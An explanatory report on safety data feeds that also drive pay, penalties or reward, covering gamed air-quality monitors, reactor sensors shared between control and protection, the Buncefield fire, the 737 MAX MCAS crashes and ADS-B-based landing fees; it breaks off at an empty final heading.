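# Safety data feeds that are also used to score, pay or train

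## How one data feed comes to serve both safety and a reward

Many instruments that warn people of danger also supply the numbers used to decide pay, punishment or permission. Outdoor air monitors, for example, measure fine particles (PM2.5), which are 2.5 micrometres across or smaller and harm the heart and lungs. Officials publish the readings and, on bad days, advise people to cut down on outdoor activity. The same readings, averaged over three years, determine whether a US area meets the federal annual limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre. If an area fails, the state must draw up a plan to clean the air, and factories may have to pay for stricter controls. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) cites a local estimate that even narrowly failing to meet federal air standards could cost the San Antonio region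 as much as $27.5 billion.

These networks are meant to serve both purposes. The US Environmental Protection Agency's design criteria require them to give the public timely data and to support compliance with the standards (EPA, 2021).

Such a monitor produces a *shared feed*, a stream of readings or reports that serves a safety function and also enters a rewarded measure or a controller's target. The *safety function* is the use of the feed to detect danger and trigger a warning, a shutdown or human attention. The *rewarded measure* is a number, computed from the feed, on which payment, punishment, access or training reward (the score from which an AI system learns) depends. For the air monitor, it is the three-year average. *Optimization pressure* is sustained effort by a person, firm or program to improve the rewarded measure. A factory that fits better filters is applying optimization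 pressure in a way that also makes the air cleaner. Problems start when there is an easier way to improve the number than cleaning the air.

### Why feeds get reused

Designers usually have a reason for reusing safety data. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists questions a designer should ask about a possible metric, including whether the data already exist and what they cost to collect. A safety sensor's data already exist, and reusing them adds little cost. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that a continuous PM2.5 monitor costs about $22,000 a year and a filter-based one about $41,000. The United States had 956 PM2.5 sites in 2023, so a duplicate network built only to judge compliance would cost over $21 million a year, even if it used only continuous monitors.

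The safety sensor is also likely to be the best instrument available, because regulators set requirements for its precision, bias and completeness. A payer who installed a less accurate meter would invite disputes over every bill. Where the law already requires an operator to run the sensor, the payer doesn't have to negotiate access to a new one.

The feed's track record is another reason it gets used for rewards. For years, low readings have gone with low danger, and whoever designs the reward assumes this will continue. But the record comes from a time when nobody stood to gain by lowering the readings without lowering the danger.

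### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart met this problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each bank chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that any pattern observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. He describes this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation.

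In that sense, Goodhart's law concerns a relationship between two quantities, and it can hold without anyone cheating. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularity may be real and still depend on the institutions in force during the period the data cover. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is blunter than Goodhart's, because he described a tendency, which means some measures may stay good after becoming targets.

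The social psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Police departments were one of his examples. Where superiors judged a department by the share of crimes it solved, officers could raise the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. This was hard to catch because nobody else kept a record of complaints.

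Manheim distinguishes Campbell's concern, that participants exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, that an inference fails after the rules change. Both problems can affect a shared feed. An engineer who has learned to treat a reading under the limit as safe may be wrong because somebody tampered with the sensor, or because a new payment rule changed how everyone runs their equipment.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four kinds. *Regressional* failure comes from noise alone. If each reading is the true value plus a random error, then picking the best readings also picks the luckiest errors, so a company that rewards the plant with the lowest gas reading partly rewards a detector that happens to read low. This happens with every imperfect measure. *Extremal* failure occurs when conditions move outside the range in which the relationship held, as with a wind gauge that reads too low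 in winds beyond its design tolerance. In *causal* failure, intervening breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, someone who sites windmills by measured wind speed will slow the wind once they have built enough of them. *Adversarial* failure involves another party with its own aims, such as a factory that saves its dirtiest work for days when the monitor is off. The four often occur together. They also matter more as the proxy is optimized more strongly, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant think they are especially important for AI.

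### Shading, withholding, displacement and retuning

Air monitoring has produced an example, or at least an accusation, of each main way in which a feed gets worse.

*Shading* means reporting or recording a value that is better than the true one. In November 2026, an opposition party in Delhi alleged that someone was sprinkling monitoring stations with water to lower the readings, according to Hindustan Times' *AAP alleges AQI data manipulation in Delhi* (2026). This is an accusation by political rivals, not a finding. Water can settle the dust around a station's inlet, so that the instrument correctly measures air that is cleaner than in the rest of the city.

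*Withholding* means switching off a sensor, or skipping or not submitting a reading, because the reading would have unwelcome consequences. US rules leave room for this, since they typically let a monitor miss a quarter of its required samples. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local agencies use that slack on polluted days. They used pollution alerts to identify days when the government expected bad air. Across 21 alerts in Jersey City between 2007 and 2014, one rooftop monitor's sampling rate fell by 33% on alert days. They then tested 1,359 monitors, comparing each with placebo runs that used random alert dates, and found clusters of similar behaviour in at least 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties that already failed the standard were 64% more likely to show the pattern than those in other counties in the same state.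 EPA officials suggested that agencies may instead take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that any such maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks.

*Displacement* is behaviour that keeps the measured reading good while risk moves to something unmeasured or less penalized. Sadasivam and Aldern describe a case at Oxbow Calcining's plant in Port Arthur, Texas, in Grist's *Any Way the Wind Blows* (2023). Employees received a notification on their phones when a nearby monitor recorded a spike. They shut down the kilns when the wind blew toward the monitor and ran them as usual when it blew elsewhere, so even a monitor that worked perfectly could miss the pollution.

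Risk can also shift to times when no one is measuring. Some US monitors sample the air only every third or sixth day, on a calendar that the EPA posted online until late 2024. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days.

The people who run a feed can also *retune* it by lengthening a filter's averaging time, raising an alarm limit, or dropping readings they consider untypical. They often have a good reason, since staff soon ignore an alarm that sounds every night for nothing. But the same adjustment also makes the rewarded measure look better. The Guardian's *Where days of the worst air pollution are being removed* (2023) maps bad-air days missing from official EPA statistics and regulatory decisions, and counts 166 days excluded in California counties since 2016. Those removals affect the compliance figure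 but not alarm limits. They do fit Goodhart's remark, omitted from popular versions of his law, that authorities often want to show they met a target they set and may be lenient about manipulation for that reason.

### A small model of an alarm

It takes surprisingly little shading to disable an alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds when a reading *R* exceeds 150, and that

*R* = *T* − *s* + *e*,

where *T* is the true value, *s* is the shading and *e* is random noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Let the true value be 155, which is dangerous. The chance that the alarm sounds is Φ((155 − *s* − 150)/5), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean.

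| Shading | Average reading | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155 | 84% |
| 5 | 150 | 50% |
| 10 | 145 | 16% |

Shading the reading by 10, less than 7% of the true value, cuts the share of dangerous events the alarm catches from about 84% to 16%. A more precise instrument then catches even fewer, because only noise can push the shaded reading over the limit. Averaging four readings with independent noise halves the standard deviation to 2.5, which lowers detection from 16% to 2% with shading of 10. Without shading, the same averaging raises detection from 84% to 98%.

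If the shading is constant and known, the engineer can easily correct for it by lowering the limit. When everyone shades by 5, lowering the limit to 145 returns detection to 84%. At a harmless true value of 140, the false alarm rate is 2%, the same as with unshaded readings and a limit of 150.

If half the operators report honestly and half shade by 10, the average shading is still 5, so the engineer again sets the limit at 145. Detection is 98% among honest operators, 50% among those who shade, and 74% overall. False alarms at a harmless level of 140 rise from 2% to 8%, and nearly all of them come from honest operators. To restore 84% detection among those who shade, the engineer would have to lower the limit to 140, and an honest operator at a level of 140 would then trip the alarm half the time.

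In practice the engineer does not know who shades their readings, or when. Each reading gives one number for two unknowns, the true value and the shading. More readings from the same sensor do not separate them, and neither does calibrating on quiet days if the bias appears only when there is something to gain. The air data have the same problem, although there the bias comes from the choice of days and not from false readings. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's summary of Zou's results, air near monitors on the one-day-in-six schedule averaged 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution approached the legal standard and was almost zero when the same county had recently had good air, so someone who checked only during the good spells would have found almost no bias. Zou could detect it because the satellite gave an *independent reading*,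 a second measurement of the same quantity that the optimizer is not rewarded on and cannot influence.

### What counts as evidence of harm

An incentive to spoil a feed is a reason to check for harm, but it isn't evidence of harm. That evidence can be a changed feed, a missed warning or an accident, and each needs more proof than the one before.

To show that a feed has been changed, an investigator needs a difference between the feed and an independent reading, or a shift in reporting that follows the incentive. Zou's result is strong evidence because the gap in pollution between days when monitors were on and off grew with the risk of a penalty, and vanished when an agency permanently closed a monitor. The EPA Office of Inspector General's result is weaker. Its staff compared modelled pollution on the two kinds of days and found it about 4% higher on off days near daily monitors and 9%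 higher near those that run one day in three. They stated that this did not show malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the findings, but it accepted both of the office's recommendations. The two studies found the gap in different places. Zou found it at one-day-in-six monitors, for which the inspector general's analysis was inconclusive, and at one-day-in-three monitors only when they were far from a daily one. It seems well established that air gets dirtier when some monitors are off, but not how much of this is deliberate.

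A damaged feed causes a missed warning only when an intact feed would have alerted someone in time and the damaged one did not. On the Jersey City alert days, a forecast had already warned the public, so the missing data harmed the compliance record instead. *Delhi releases missing Diwali-night data* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that readings from several Delhi stations went missing in November 2026 on the night of Diwali, a festival celebrated with fireworks, and that the authorities released them nearly a day later. At the worst site, PM2.5 had passed 3,700 micrograms per cubic metre. The release filled the gap in the record but came too late for residents deciding that night whether to go outside. The delay alone does not show whether anyone held the data back on purpose.

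Warnings are useful even when no one can identify the people they saved. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition describes a study of 57 cities in northern China in which restrictions triggered by pollution alerts cut particulate levels to 20–40% below what a model predicted for the same days without an alert.

Showing that an incentive caused an accident requires the longest chain of evidence: the incentive, an altered reading, a protective action that did not happen, and an injury or loss that the action would have prevented. The investigator must also rule out ordinary breakdowns, including common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two functions assumed to be independent. The air-monitoring evidence does not establish this full chain. Mu and colleagues put the forgone health benefits at about $67 million per strategically operated monitor, but they calculated this from estimated pollution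 levels and did not trace anyone's illness to a missing reading. A long run without accidents is also weak evidence that a feed is sound. In the alarm model, shading of 10 has no visible consequence until the true value reaches 155.

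## Sensors shared by control and protection in reactors, fuel tanks and airliners

A shared sensor can cause an accident even when nobody has a reason to distort its reading. In many machines, an automatic controller uses the same measurement that should trigger an alarm or a shutdown. Failures of this kind show how much harm sharing a sensor does without any optimization pressure.

### One failed sensor in a reactor

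The pressurized water reactor is the most common type in US power plants. Hot water from the reactor flows through tubes inside a vessel called a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water around them. The boiling carries heat away from the reactor, so the vessel must not run dry. A controller holds the water level steady by adjusting the inflow of fresh water, or feedwater. If the level still falls too low, a protection system triggers a reactor shutdown, called a *trip*.

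*Advanced Digital Feedwater Control System Median Signal Selector* (Erin and Adams, 1988), a Westinghouse report on the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, explains why Westinghouse designs take many control signals from the protection sensors. Control and protection need nearly the same measurements, including water level. If both use one sensor, their readings cannot drift apart, which makes needless trips less likely, and technicians have fewer instruments to calibrate. Isolation devices between the two systems keep an electrical fault in the controller from spreading to the protection circuits.

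Isolation does not help when the reading itself is wrong. Suppose a steam generator has three level channels, A, B and C, each consisting of a sensor and its wiring. The reactor trips when at least two channels read below 15%, so one faulty channel cannot shut the plant down. The controller uses channel A's reading to keep the level at 50%.

1. Channel A fails and reads 100%, although the real level is 50%.
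2. The controller closes the feedwater valve.
3. Water keeps boiling off and the real level falls. Channel A still reads 100%, so the valve stays closed.
4. The level drops below 15%. Channels B and C should now both read low and trip the reactor.
5. If B has also failed, only C reads low. One channel is not enough, and the reactor keeps running while the vessel dries out.

If a fourth channel, D, is added and any two of the four can trip the reactor, C and D still trip it at step 5.

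If the controller had its own sensor, the failure of channel A would not change the water level, and a shortage would require an unrelated fault at the same time. When the controller shares a sensor with the protection system, the failure that causes the shortage also disables one of the channels that should detect it.

The table shows how much this matters, assuming that each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real drop and a 1% chance of giving a false low reading, and that the channels have no faults in common.

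| Channels needed to trip | Misses a real drop, all channels in service | Misses a real drop, one channel already stuck high | False trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 0.01% | 1% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.03% | 0.06% |

If one channel is stuck high, a two-of-three system needs both remaining channels to work and misses about one real drop in 50. A two-of-four system with the same fault needs only two of its three remaining channels, like an ordinary two-of-three system.

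### What the US rules require

In the United States, Criterion 24 of the General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, allows control and protection to share a sensor only if losing any single shared channel, through failure or removal from service, leaves "intact a system satisfying all reliability, redundancy, and independence requirements" of protection. Those requirements include surviving a single failure, which channels B and C in the example cannot do once A is lost, because the trip then needs both. The criterion also limits connections between the two systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

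Standards from the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, state the criterion in a form that designers can check. Prairie Island had to meet the 1971 version of IEEE 279. Under that version, if a random failure both causes a dangerous control action and disables a protection channel, the remaining channels must be able to act even after a second random failure. Step 5 therefore assumes that B has failed too.

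Its successor, IEEE 603, covers any single credible event together with all its consequences. In the decision chart that IEEE (1995) issued as a correction to the standard, the designer postulates such an event and determines whether it makes a non-safety system act. Clause 6.3 applies if that action creates a need for protection while the same event blocks the main protection channels. The designer must then either provide alternate channels that the event cannot disable, such as ones that measure a different quantity, or add separate equipment that detects the event and limits the damage. The design must still work while a channel is out for maintenance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which version a plant must follow depends on its licensing date and other criteria.

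### Letting the middle reading steer

Engineers had previously dealt with the steam generator problem by adding a fourth level channel. At Prairie Island, Erin and Adams kept three channels and used a *median signal selector*, which passes the middle of the three level signals to the controller. If the readings are 30%, 40% and 50%, the controller receives 40%.

Suppose again that the real level is 50% and channel A fails at 100%. The three readings are 100%, 50% and 50%, so the median is 50% and the controller does not move the valve. The same happens if A fails at zero. When the two good sensors differ slightly, the median still stays within the range of their readings. With A stuck at 100%, a controller that held the average at 50% instead would let the real level fall to 25%, because (100 + 25 + 25)/3 = 50.

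Channel A remains failed even with the selector, so a two-of-three trip still needs both B and C. But the failure no longer drains the vessel, so a missed trip now requires a second failure and an unrelated loss of water.

Prairie Island gave up one safeguard, the trip for low feedwater flow. Erin and Adams used the median selector to justify removing it. They expected less fatigue in critical components and more reliable feedwater control. They acknowledged that the selector keeps control and protection separate only while it correctly picks the median, so it runs its own diagnostics and technicians can test it while the plant operates. Erin (1989) describes the same device for the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

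### When the sensors fail together

Voting and median selection both work only if most of the sensors are right. If A and B both stick at 100%, the median is 100% and the two-of-three trip cannot act. Two unrelated faults would rarely coincide like this, but a technician who calibrates every channel against the same faulty instrument can make them all wrong at once.

The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, uses the term "common-cause failure" only for simultaneous failures that a single event sets off. Computers make these failures harder to rule out, because a software flaw may be present in every channel that runs the software. The IAEA notes that engineers still debate how to show that a computer-based safety system has no such flaw.

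Even a small share of common-cause failures outweighs the benefit of more channels. Suppose that one channel failure in twenty comes from something that disables all the channels at once. With the 1% failure rate used above, such events alone make the system miss 0.05% of real drops, more than a hundred times the 0.0004% in the table for two of four. A fifth identical channel would hardly lower that rate, though a sensor that measures something else might.

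Payment could also be a common cause of sensor error. An operator who earns more when readings are low has a reason to bias every sensor low, and taking the median of three sensors would not remove that bias.

### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank could hold 6 million litres. Supervisors controlled the filling and followed the level on a display fed by a gauge in the tank. The same gauge drove three alarms, set at successively higher levels.

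*Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority (the two British regulators responsible for major industrial hazards), describes how a tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while petrol kept flowing in. The reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so no alarm sounded. The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when to act, so this one fault disabled both their means of controlling the tank and their warning that it was overfilling.

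The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded its own alarm. Technicians tested the switch by moving a lever, and then had to padlock it in its working position. Staff at Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering. They left it off, and the switch did not work that night.

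Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, probably ignited by a spark from the firewater pump as it started. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people but killed no one. The fire burned for five days. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response* by the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

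The gauge and the switch failed for different mechanical reasons, so this was not a common-cause failure in the IAEA's sense, but they shared a maintenance contractor and a poor system for recording faults. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and did not always log the fault. As the gauge became less reliable, the site depended more on the switch, and managers never examined the two devices' weaknesses together.

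The flow of petrol could have provided an independent check on the level gauge. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the pipeline delivered about 9% of the tank's capacity every hour, so an unchanging level should have looked wrong unless tankers were drawing petrol off just as fast. But the supervisors had no direct reading of this flow, and it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion without their knowledge. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the gauge system could raise an alarm when a level did not move as intended, but that nobody seems to have set this up correctly for Tank 912. The Competent Authority mentions a similar alarm only in later versions of the system.

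No one earned money from the gauge's reading, but money did affect how the depot ran. Staff gave priority to two pipelines they did not control because they feared the operator would be penalised for slowing them. The judge who sentenced the companies blamed the failings more on slackness, inefficiency and complacency than on cost cutting.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX has a small vane on each side of its nose to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Readings from these two sensors help trigger the stick shaker, which vibrates the pilots' controls to warn of a stall.

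On the MAX, the vanes also fed an automatic system called MCAS, which acted on the reading from one vane. The aircraft's larger engines sat higher and farther forward than those of earlier 737s, and near a stall the control column would have felt lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

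The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, found the same sequence in both accidents. One vane sent a falsely high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. Each command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. Pilots could counter it with electric switches, but MCAS reset when they released the switches and acted again five seconds later. MCAS did not adjust each command for how far the stabilizer had already moved. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

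Lion Air Flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had replaced one of the plane's two angle-of-attack vanes the day before, and nobody detected that the new one was off by 21 degrees (Keneally, 2019, *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*). Boeing had meant every MAX to display a message when the two vanes disagreed, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing alert kept crews from documenting the miscalibrated sensor (AirlineRatings, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

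The previous crew on the same aircraft had encountered the same fault, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could handle the fault, and after the crash it ordered a revised emergency procedure while work on a permanent fix continued. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA then grounded the MAX and required a design whose safety did not depend on how quickly pilots carried out a procedure.

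The evidence linking the wrong readings to the deaths is much more complete here than in the air-monitoring cases. Flight recorders from both aircraft captured the sensor failure, the movement of the stabilizer and the crews' inability to manage it. The FAA wrote its review before Ethiopian investigators had finished theirs, and left others to assess airline maintenance and pilot training.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS uses both angle-of-attack vanes. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, because two readings alone can't show which sensor is wrong. Designers can accept that because MCAS matters only in conditions that an airliner rarely enters, but a reactor's low-water trip has to stay available even when two sensors disagree.

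When the vanes agree within 5.5 degrees, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous output. Because the previous output is not an independent reading, this mainly smooths out an oscillating signal. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle rises, and a further limit leaves the pilots enough control with the column alone. The disagreement message works on every aircraft. MCAS still relies on a single vane if the electronics detect that the other sensor's circuit has failed. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the new limits would confine any false activation to a single command.

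A later upgrade helps identify the faulty vane. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check each vane against how it should move in particular situations. At takeoff, for example, a vane should swing briefly to a high value and then return to near zero as the aircraft gains speed. If it does not, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and tells the pilots which vane has failed. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and reported that the monitors would have caught every vane failure they found. This search is good evidence about familiar faults, but it cannot cover kinds of failure that have not yet occurred.

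The FAA certified the MAX 10, the first model with the upgrade, on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). That started the legal deadlines described in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). Newly built MAX aircraft must have the enhancements from October 2027, and airlines must retrofit the rest by October 2029.

### The case against more sensors

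Every extra sensor costs money to buy and maintain, and can give a wrong reading. In the table, changing the trip rule from two of three sensors to two of four doubles the rate of false trips. In the mid-1980s, the US nuclear industry set a goal of reducing unnecessary trips, according to *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control* (Thomas, 2012). False warnings can also be dangerous. Canada's aviation regulator found that the constant noise and vibration of the stick shaker made it harder for pilots to keep flying safely, and required Boeing to add a switch to silence it.

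Maintenance is a harder objection to answer, because maintenance errors contributed to both Buncefield and the Lion Air crash. A workshop miscalibrated the Lion Air vane during a repair, and at Buncefield the switch's lever was left unsecured after a routine test. Each additional device creates another opportunity for such mistakes. Some plants also don't need separation. NRC guidance for non-power reactors and similar facilities accepts that most can pose very little risk to the public without separating reactor protection from other subsystems.

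Engineers reply that better logic can reduce these drawbacks. With two-of-four voting, technicians can take one channel out for testing and still have a working two-of-three system. False trips remain far rarer than when any single sensor can shut the plant down. Median selection needs no additional sensor. Comparing sensors also catches maintenance errors. The 21-degree error on the Lion Air aircraft, for example, was nearly four times the difference that the redesigned MAX allows between its sensors. The FAA also added maintenance checks, including a final independent check after each vane repair and a test of both vanes before any grounded MAX returned to service.

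After Buncefield, the investigation board also favoured more protection. In the first 16 recommendations of *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*, it called for stronger systems to keep fuel in the tank. The depot's history shows that buying the equipment is not enough. Staff knew by early April 2004 that an earlier switch on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank and had no replacement switch until July.

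## Aircraft position broadcasts used to charge landing fees

Some US airports use the positions that aircraft broadcast to work out who owes a landing fee, so a pilot may be able to save money by switching off the transmitter, which is a safety device. By contrast, nobody at Buncefield stood to gain from a stuck gauge.

### What an aircraft broadcasts

The device is part of Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. *ADS-B Out* is a transmitter that sends the aircraft's identity, GPS position, altitude and ground speed to ground stations and other aircraft. *ADS-B In* is a receiver that shows the pilot nearby traffic and weather (EconoTimes, *Congressional Package Would Require ADS-B In by Dec. 31, 2031*, 2026). An aircraft with only the transmitter cannot receive other aircraft's broadcasts.

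The system is "dependent" because the position comes from the aircraft's own navigation equipment. This lets air traffic controllers follow aircraft where there is no radar coverage, but only while the aircraft keep transmitting.

The FAA began requiring ADS-B Out in 2020 for aircraft flying near busy airports, according to State Aviation Journal's *AOPA Asks FAA to Block Aircraft Tracking for Fees*. Private owners paid for the equipment themselves. General Aviation News (2024) reported that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents them, put the cost at $6,000 or more per aircraft and $1 billion in total. AOPA has since given lower totals of just over $500 million and $600 million.

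ADS-B In is still optional. Congress has come under pressure to require it because an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a warning system using ADS-B In could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The helicopter had no working ADS-B Out, but the NTSB testified that this did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the airliner had no ADS-B In. Ground stations can relay radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In, so their crews can sometimes see an aircraft that isn't broadcasting.

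### From a broadcast to an invoice

According to the trade blog FLYING411, the billing system follows an aircraft's ADS-B signal while a camera photographs the registration number on its tail as it lands. Software matches the two, calculates the fee and sends the owner an invoice. Companies find out whom to bill by looking up the registration number in the FAA's aircraft registry, according to Jim Coon, AOPA's head of government affairs, in *Proposed ADS-B bill will protect general aviation* (2025).

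More than 100 US airports have signed up to one such program, PlanePass, run by Vector Airport Systems. It tracks aircraft using ADS-B "and other means", according to AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026). AOPA also gives a figure of more than 100, but for airports that have begun to charge fees.

Two unverified reader accounts in *Slow start for legislation that could rein in ADS-B misuse* (Sclair, 2025) describe very different charges. One reader mentions a $20 landing fee at a privately owned airport. Another says a county used ADS-B data on how long his plane had been at its airport to send him three years of property tax bills. He says the bills totaled more than 20% of what he had paid for the plane, and that he was considering refitting his old transponder, which does not broadcast a GPS position. A bill that large would be a much stronger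 reason to stop broadcasting a position than a $20 fee.

The same broadcasts are therefore used for both safety and billing. Owners save money by keeping down the number of landings, or days on the ground, recorded against their aircraft. Some do this by using other airports. A pilot from Kissimmee, Florida, commenting on Coon's article, reports a large boycott of the city's airport since it introduced fees collected through Vector. Owners can also lower the recorded number by withholding the broadcast, which takes less effort than flying to another airport.

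### Are pilots switching off?

A pilot who turns off the transmitter to avoid a landing fee can still track other broadcasting aircraft with a separate receiver. The pilots of those aircraft no longer receive his position, so they bear much of the risk he takes. He also breaks the rules if he does this in airspace where ADS-B Out is compulsory.

The evidence that pilots turn off ADS-B to avoid landing fees is weak. According to AVweb, an aviation news site, AOPA leaders warned at an association meeting in April 2026 that some pilots had reported shutting off their equipment near airports they believed were using the data for billing. That is a second-hand report from an organisation campaigning to ban billing based on ADS-B data. The airports' side has acknowledged only threats. Todd Hauptli, head of the American Association of Airport Executives (AAAE), told a Senate hearing in June 2026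 that some pilots had threatened to turn ADS-B off to avoid the fees.

FLYING's *FAA Administrator on ADS-B Billing* quotes FAA administrator Bryan Bedford as saying in April 2026 that the agency would want to "throw the penalty flag" if people were making bad safety decisions to avoid charges. He did not say that anyone had made such decisions. In May he told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA frowns on using the data to collect revenue.

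In these statements, Hauptli, Bedford and AOPA's leaders gave no count of switch-offs and described no missed warning or collision that resulted from a switch-off. The harm is plausible and widely feared, but these statements do not demonstrate it.

Where an airport already photographs tail numbers, an analyst could measure whether pilots switch off their broadcasts to avoid the landing fee. The photographs provide an independent record of landings, so the analyst could compare the share with no matching broadcast before and after the fee began. Comparing that change with the change at similar airports without fees would help to rule out equipment faults. The analyst would need the share of landings rather than the number of broadcasts, which also falls if pilots boycott the airport.

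Pilots can also respond by never installing the transmitter or by flying less. In a letter covered by AIN's *AOPA Asks FAA to Block ADS-B Tracking for Fees* (2024), AOPA's then president, Mark Baker, warned the FAA of both responses and separately argued that pilots who fly less lose proficiency. Only the first response comes from using a safety device to collect the fee, because a landing fee discourages flying however the airport collects it.

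### How much a few missing broadcasts matter

Two aircraft can see each other through ADS-B only if both broadcast. If a share *p* of aircraft broadcast, independently of one another, the probability that both aircraft in a random pair broadcast is *p*².

| Share of aircraft broadcasting | Both in a pair broadcast | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
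| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 4% |

When nearly all aircraft broadcast their positions, every 1% that stop reduces the share of pairs in which both aircraft are visible by about two percentage points. If 80% broadcast, more than a third of pairs include at least one aircraft that does not.

If every aircraft has a receiver, one broadcast is enough to alert one of the two pilots, so only the 4% of pairs in the last column get no direct signal, rather than a third of pairs. When only one aircraft broadcasts, though, only one pilot knows to turn away, and there is no second alerted pilot to make up for a mistake.

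Receivers matter more than this suggests, because many aircraft lack one. Let *p* be the share of aircraft that broadcast and *q* the share with ADS-B In. A given pilot gets a direct warning of the other aircraft with probability *pq*, so at least one of the two pilots gets a warning with probability 1 − (1 − *pq*)². If half of all aircraft have receivers, this is 72% when 95% broadcast and 64% when 80% do. With 80% broadcasting, fitting receivers to the other half would raise the probability from 64% to 96%. In this simplified model, requiring ADS-B In could therefore raise the chance of a warning far more than a moderate number of switch-offs would lower it. The model leaves out radar, controllers and pilots looking out of the window.

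A national average could also hide the problem. Suppose that 80% of aircraft broadcast near the quarter of airports that bill, and all aircraft broadcast near the rest. If all the airports are equally busy, the average is 95%, but in more than a third of aircraft pairs near the billing airports, at least one aircraft is not broadcasting. Airports are also where many aircraft converge on the same runway.

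### The airports' case

According to AVweb, Hauptli argued to the Senate that airports use ADS-B to collect existing landing fees, which help pay for safety projects. Senator Jerry Moran suggested that pilots were "already required" to pay these fees, and Hauptli agreed. On this view, a ban would help people avoid fees they already owe, and the danger comes from pilots who would rather switch off a safety device than pay.

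*Threat to Airport Self-Sufficiency* (2025), by the two main airport trade associations, ACI-NA and AAAE, makes a fuller case for using ADS-B data to bill aircraft. Federal law requires airports to be as self-sustaining as possible. The associations argue that if airports cannot collect from some private aircraft, they must charge other users more, which could make it harder for small airports to attract airlines. They also say that automated billing costs less than the alternatives. Airports that take federal grants must already charge fair and non-discriminatory rates, and the FAA handles complaints. Airports also use ADS-B data for safety management and noise complaints, and the associations say airports "cannot realistically separate" the data they use for safety from the data they use for billing.

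The consumer group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy has attacked the proposed federal ban as a tax break for people who own private aircraft. It argues that state and local governments could also lose revenue from aircraft taxes. Ryan (2026), in *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act*, reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the revenue losses to be small. In a poll the group commissioned, 36% of likely voters supported the ban and 25% opposed it. After hearing arguments from both sides, 28% supported it and 49% opposed it.

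### The pilots' reply

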